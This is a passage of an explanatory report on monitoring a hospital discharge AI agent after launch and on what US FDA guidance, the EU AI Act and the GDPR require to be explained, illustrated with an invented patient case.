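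According to Kallur, hospitals should keep reviewing an agent's evidence and authority after launch. They could give the agent more freedom if it does well, and should reduce its freedom if it does badly. It is easier to agree on when to reduce it before launch, because once a ward depends on the agent, there will always be a reason to give it another month. The executives could decide in advance that the agent goes back to silent mode if reviewers find more than 5% of its discharge recommendations unsafe.

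The AMA judges accountability by each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risk and ability to prevent harm. When the agent missed Mrs. K.'s potassium of 5.7, the IT department controlled the outdated copy of the laboratory data, and the vendor decided whether the agent would check a result's date. The physician had the authority to refuse the discharge, but could use it only if the screen showed that the sample was two days old. By the AMA's test, much of the responsibility lies with the IT department and the vendor, although the physician signed the discharge. A hospital that wants responsibility divided this way should write that into the contract before the first incident.

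### What to monitor after launch

*ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that HTI-5 also ends federal certification checks on whether developers monitor for declining performance. Hospitals that want this monitoring will mostly have to do it themselves or pay the vendor to do it. The agent's traces supply much of the data, but the hospital must add the outcomes.

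**Overrides.** Staff should record each recommendation they reject or reverse, the reason, and roughly how long the review took. These records let reviewers see how often people overrule the AI and ask whether it was wrong. For example, Medicare is piloting AI in six states to screen requests for treatment. Nonalgorithmic cites figures from Texas, where the AI approved 62% of requests and 84% had approval after human review, so people reversed more than half of the AI's non-approvals. This does not prove that the AI was wrong that often, because a cautious system may pass every doubtful case to a person.

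**Errors by patient group.** An overall error rate can hide a group that the agent serves badly. Suppose reviewers check 500 recommendations:

| Patients | Reviewed | Unsafe | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 75, normal kidney function | 300 | 6 | 2% |
| 75 or over, normal kidney function | 150 | 6 | 4% |
| Reduced kidney function | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| **All** | **500** | **22** | **4.4%** |

The total error rate is below the 5% that would send the agent back to silent mode, but the rate for patients with reduced kidney function is ten times that of the first group. Only 50 patients with reduced kidney function were tested, so the true rate for them could be between about 11% and 33%. Even the lower end would justify stopping recommendations for those patients until somebody finds the cause.

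The hospital also has to choose the right measure of error. California's letter describes a widely used algorithm that selected patients for extra care by predicting their healthcare costs. Black patients tended to have lower costs because they had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. A hospital would detect this problem only by comparing the predictions with patients' health rather than with their actual costs. Readmission is a similarly flawed measure of unsafe discharge because it leaves out patients who die at home or go to another hospital.

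Bookings also need checking by patient group, even though they seem harmless. The University of California San Francisco found that an algorithm for predicting missed appointments led to more double-booking of poorer and marginalised patients, who would then be more likely to wait or be turned away. An agent that learned to give Mrs. K. the less popular slots could disadvantage her in a similar way without making a clinical error.

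A model's performance can decline as patients, treatments or record-keeping change, which is called drift. A simple check is to add up the predicted risks and compare the total with the number of patients who returned. If the risk model gives 1,000 patients an average risk of 12%, about 120 should return within 30 days. If 170 do, the 12% on Mrs. K.'s screen is too low.

This check takes more than a month, so the hospital also needs a faster signal, such as the number of patients on the agent's list each morning. If that number suddenly doubles, the cause may be harmless, but someone should look for it the same day. The agent's success can also look like drift in the risk model. If its bookings improve follow-up and fewer patients return, the model will seem to overestimate risk. Someone who corrected the estimates without considering this might reduce the follow-up that had kept patients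 well.

**Version changes.** A test result applies only to the version tested, and the discharge agent's language model, instructions, risk model, guideline library and laboratory data feed can each change separately. The contract should require the vendor to announce changes before they take effect. The hospital can keep a fixed set of perhaps 300 past cases, run them through the old and new versions, and have clinicians read every case where the recommendation differs. It should first run the old version twice to see how many answers differ by chance.

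The test set should include cases that once went wrong. Mrs. K.'s case belongs in it, with the laboratory copy containing the old potassium result of 4.3 but not the newer 5.7. If a new version of the agent again writes "potassium normal" without a date, it should not be used on the ward, however well it does on the other 299 cases.

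## What the law requires to be explained

The law determines some of what hospitals and their vendors must explain to other people. In the United States, giving doctors recommendations they can review for themselves helps keep software outside medical device regulation. European law instead imposes duties on vendors and hospitals and gives patients some rights to an explanation.

### The American test

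The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, so a vendor can sell it without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The vendor must intend the software to meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
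3. It gives a health professional recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Only the fourth condition depends on explanation. The FDA interprets all four in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 29 January to replace a version from 6 January. The guidance is not binding, and vendors may make review possible in other ways. The FDA recommends four kinds of plain-language disclosure, however complex or secret the software is. The right-hand column applies them to the discharge agent, with invented details.

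| What the FDA recommends disclosing | What the discharge agent's vendor might write |
|---|---|
| Purpose, users and patients | For physicians on medical wards; not for dialysis patients |
| Inputs, how to obtain them, and the quality they need | Notes, tablets, vital signs and blood results; potassium no more than 24 hours old |
| How developers built and tested it, on what data, with what results | A language model compares the record with your guideline; tested on 2,000 past discharges from four city hospitals; less accurate when kidney function is poor |
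| What is known and unknown about this patient | Potassium 4.3, sample two days old; no record found of who helps at home |

The vendor can put the first three in a manual, but the last has to appear with each recommendation. Only the last might have prevented Mrs. K.'s discharge. The FDA also advises vendors to show the most important information first and avoid overloading the reader. Some vendors may have to test whether professionals can use the information they see.

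In the FDA's view, software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything. The FDA used to treat urgency as a problem under the third condition. The law firm Covington points out that this change makes little difference in practice, and that the FDA still has not defined "time-critical". In the FDA's examples, it does not plan to enforce device rules against software that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event from ordinary clinical data, but it does plan to enforce them if the same software predicts an event within 24 hours.

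The FDA is concerned about automation bias, which it expects to be worse when people are rushed. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* objects that the FDA cites only a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. Newer experiments on clinicians are much better evidence that the bias exists, although most of those described earlier did not vary how much time people had.

Discharge is not usually urgent in this sense, since Mrs. K. could wait until the afternoon. But a physician with one minute per patient also has no time to review the basis for a recommendation. The condition depends on what the vendor intends, so an agent could meet it and still be used on a ward where nobody has time to check.

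### An agent that only recommends

If the agent only recommends discharge, whether it escapes device regulation depends on details that a hospital might not think to ask about.

Whether the agent meets the first condition depends partly on where "oxygen stable for 48 hours" comes from. The FDA generally treats routine vital signs as medical information, but it treats repeated or continuous measurements as a pattern, which does not meet the condition. Its examples of devices include software that looks for deterioration in hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings, even when the software takes them from the patient's record. An agent that used hourly readings would therefore probably fail the condition. One that used a nurse's routine observations might meet it, though the FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two.

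Another is how many options the agent offers. Under the third condition, the FDA expects software to inform a professional's judgement rather than direct it, for example by listing options. If only one option is clinically appropriate, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that recommends it. (The FDA could later decide to enforce them, so such software is not exempt, although Cooley describes it that way.) For Mrs. K., keeping her another night would also be appropriate, so the legal case for an agent that offered only "discharge today" would be weak. Listing "discharge today", "discharge after a repeat potassium test" and "keep in hospital" would be legally safer, although the sepsis experiment gave no evidence that lists lead to better decisions than a single recommendation.

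The FDA's examples also leave unclear whether the agent's purpose makes it a device. Software that suggests assessments before discharge or lists follow-up options after a hospital stay can be exempt. But software that predicts hospitalisation in heart failure patients from measurements such as daily heart rate and blood pressure is a device. A tool that estimates Mrs. K.'s risk of returning within 30 days is similar enough to raise concern. The vendor could argue that a single estimate at discharge is less urgent than a daily warning, and might be right, but the hospital should get that argument in writing before it buys.

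### An agent that also acts

Booking the cardiology appointment probably would not make the agent a medical device, because the same law separately exempts administrative software, including appointment scheduling. A product can combine exempt functions with regulated ones, in which case the FDA would concentrate on the regulated part.

If the agent stopped Mrs. K.'s spironolactone or discharged her on its own, no professional would see a recommendation before the agent acted. It therefore could not meet the third or fourth condition, however good its explanation was afterwards.

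A vendor might compromise by letting the agent proceed unless the physician objects within an hour. This resembles human review, but it treats silence as agreement, and a busy physician will often not respond. The FDA considers the level of automation when it applies the fourth condition, so this design would probably fail that condition too.

### Whether written reasoning counts as a basis

A language model can write a reason for every recommendation, but the reason may leave out what influenced the recommendation. The FDA's guidance supports two readings of the "basis" that a physician reviews, and whether the model's written reason qualifies depends on the reading.

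"Basis" may mean the medical grounds for the recommendation. For example, a physician reads that the guideline requires stable weight and normal potassium, checks both in the chart, and decides using their own judgement, as the law intends. This reading fits the FDA's advice to identify guidelines by date or version and to show how the patient's data match their criteria. It also fits the FDA's example of software that ranks treatments for depression, which fails partly because it does not provide the full reports of the studies it relies on. Under this reading, an unfaithful explanation, one that does not describe how the model reached its answer, can pass as long as it is true and the physician can check it.

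"Basis" may instead mean whatever produced the recommendation. The FDA wants professionals to understand "how the logic was applied for the patient". In another of its examples, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram and fails partly because doctors cannot see "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". If the words "home tomorrow?" in a colleague's note influenced the agent, they are one of those variables, and reasoning that mentions only weight and oxygen hides it. Under this reading, the vendor would need evidence, such as ablation tests, that the stated facts affected the recommendation.

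The law's purpose suggests that an explanation should give the medical grounds for an output, but the wording of the mammogram example suggests that it should give the output's actual cause. Written reasoning alone is not enough under either reading, because a physician needs links to sources to check the medical grounds, and tests are needed to tell whether the stated reasoning produced the output. Covington notes that the FDA does not address products built on generative AI, so vendors have to choose an interpretation themselves. A hospital would do better to ask for both the links and the tests.

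### The European AI Act

Most duties in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale, and systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as education, employment and access to essential services. The discharge agent would probably be high-risk as a medical device, because it informs decisions about treatment.

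| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | When it applies to medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Vendor | Output that the hospital can interpret; clear instructions for use | 2 August 2028 |
| 14 | Vendor | A design that people can oversee effectively | 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | Hospital | Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, keep logs | 2 August 2028 |
| 86 | Hospital | Explain decisions to the people affected | Only if the use is also in Annex III |

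The instructions for use under Article 13 cover much of what a model card does, including the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. Where applicable, they must also describe what the system can provide to help explain its output. "Where applicable" leaves some room for a system that offers little explanation, but the hospital must still be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately.

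Article 14 comes closer to what the German nurses asked for. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Awareness is a low standard, since planted errors misled even physicians with AI training. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also criticise the Act for dividing responsibility for this bias unevenly between vendors and the organisations that use their systems.

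*Article 26* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires hospitals to use a system according to its instructions. The invented card for the readmission-risk model warned against using it to decide on discharge. Once the rule takes effect, a hospital could not simply let the agent ignore such a warning.

Hospitals must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but *Article 26* limits this to logs "under their control". If the vendor holds Mrs. K.'s trace, the hospital has no duty to keep it, but Article 19 requires the vendor to keep logs it controls for the same minimum period. Six months is short for a hospital, since a family may take a year to complain. The law also requires the period to suit the system's purpose, which is a good argument for keeping clinical logs longer. The purchase contract should give the hospital its own copy.

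### Later dates and exceptions

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules for medical devices by a year, to 2028, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For uses listed in Annex III, the rules apply from 2 December 2027. Existing medical device law covers the agent in the meantime.

Many products will have longer to comply, because a vendor that sells the first unit of a system before the rules apply can keep selling that system under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. An agent's vendor may replace the language model several times a year, and the regulation does not specify whether that is a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those in some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

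The duties could also shrink, because the European Commission must specify by August 2027 which of them may be limited for products whose own safety law already gives equal protection. For medical devices, it can limit Articles 13 and 14, among others, but not Article 26. Employers must already support staff in learning about AI, though the same regulation clarified that they do not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

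### The right to an explanation under the AI Act

*Article 86* of the AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

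Patients may easily overestimate this right. The law grants it only for uses listed in Annex III, so being a high-risk medical device is not enough. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) describes it more broadly, as covering high-risk systems generally. Annex III includes systems that sort emergency patients by urgency and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services. A patient whom an AI triage tool had placed at the back of the queue could therefore have a claim. Mrs. K. would have to argue that deciding whether she still needs a hospital bed is a decision about eligibility, which seems hard to defend.

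Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026 because the postponement did not cover it. But the right to an explanation may have little practical use until December 2027, when the rules that define which Annex III systems are high-risk begin to apply.

### Automated decisions and Dun & Bradstreet

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, people can already ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR permits such decisions only in limited cases, and people can usually demand human intervention and contest the result.

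In the leading case on what the information must contain, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her as a poor risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain personal data equally. The information it gave her suggested that her credit was very good, despite the refusal. It refused to reveal more, claiming that its method was a trade secret.

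In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a woman was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, and that she had to be able to understand which data the company had used. The Court rejected both a complex formula and a detailed account of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. It also ruled that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

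The ruling in effect requires a faithful explanation in language that a non-expert can follow. The phrase "actually applied" rules out a reason that merely sounds sensible, so a hospital could not safely copy out the language model's own reasoning. It also could not just hand over the agent's trace. If an agent had discharged Mrs. K. by itself, a better answer would be, "The system read a potassium of 4.3 from two days earlier. With your latest result, 5.7, it would have kept you in hospital." The hospital could check this by rerunning the agent with each value, but the answer would be incomplete if the colleague's note had also affected the decision.

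An organisation that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person who asked for it may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. A hospital therefore needs a contract that requires its vendor to supply the information needed for an explanation, even if the vendor considers it a trade secret.

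### What remains undefined for patients

The GDPR right probably does not help Mrs. K., because her physician approved the discharge. Ankolekar calls this a paradox, because the human oversight meant to protect patients can weaken their claim to an explanation. An earlier judgment may narrow this gap in protection. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a contract. A physician who approves every name on the agent's list arguably draws strongly on it too. However, neither judgment involved a clinician or established how much checking a person must do for a decision to count as human.

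The booking needed no approval, but an ordinary appointment is unlikely to affect Mrs. K. significantly enough for the GDPR's restrictions on solely automated decisions to apply. A booking that delayed urgent care by six weeks might. The hospital would then have to show that the decision was lawful, which is a bigger problem than explaining it. The GDPR allows such decisions to be based on health data only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it requires safeguards in both cases.

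Even a patient with a clear right to an explanation may not get a useful one. Under Article 86, a hospital might write, "The AI suggested discharge, and your physician agreed because you were stable." That covers the AI's role and the main element of the decision, but omits the outdated potassium result. Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR specifies what a meaningful explanation must contain in a clinic or requires anyone to check that the patient understood it. Ankolekar cites figures showing that 22% to 58% of EU citizens have difficulty finding, understanding or using health information. She suggests testing explanations on patients, who should then be able to state what the system recommends, how confident it is, its main limits and the alternatives.

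The FDA's test gives American patients even less, because it concerns only what a health professional can review. Software that makes recommendations directly to patients is a device, but the test gives them no right to ask why a professional's software recommended something.

In Europe, Mrs. K. does have one right regardless of who made the decision. Under the GDPR, she can ask the hospital for a copy of her personal data, which should include the 12% risk estimate and the potassium result the agent read. She could then ask why the agent read 4.3 when the laboratory reported 5.7, without knowing anything about AI. But the AI Act's duty to tell people that AI helped make a decision about them also covers only Annex III uses, so she may never learn that an agent was involved.
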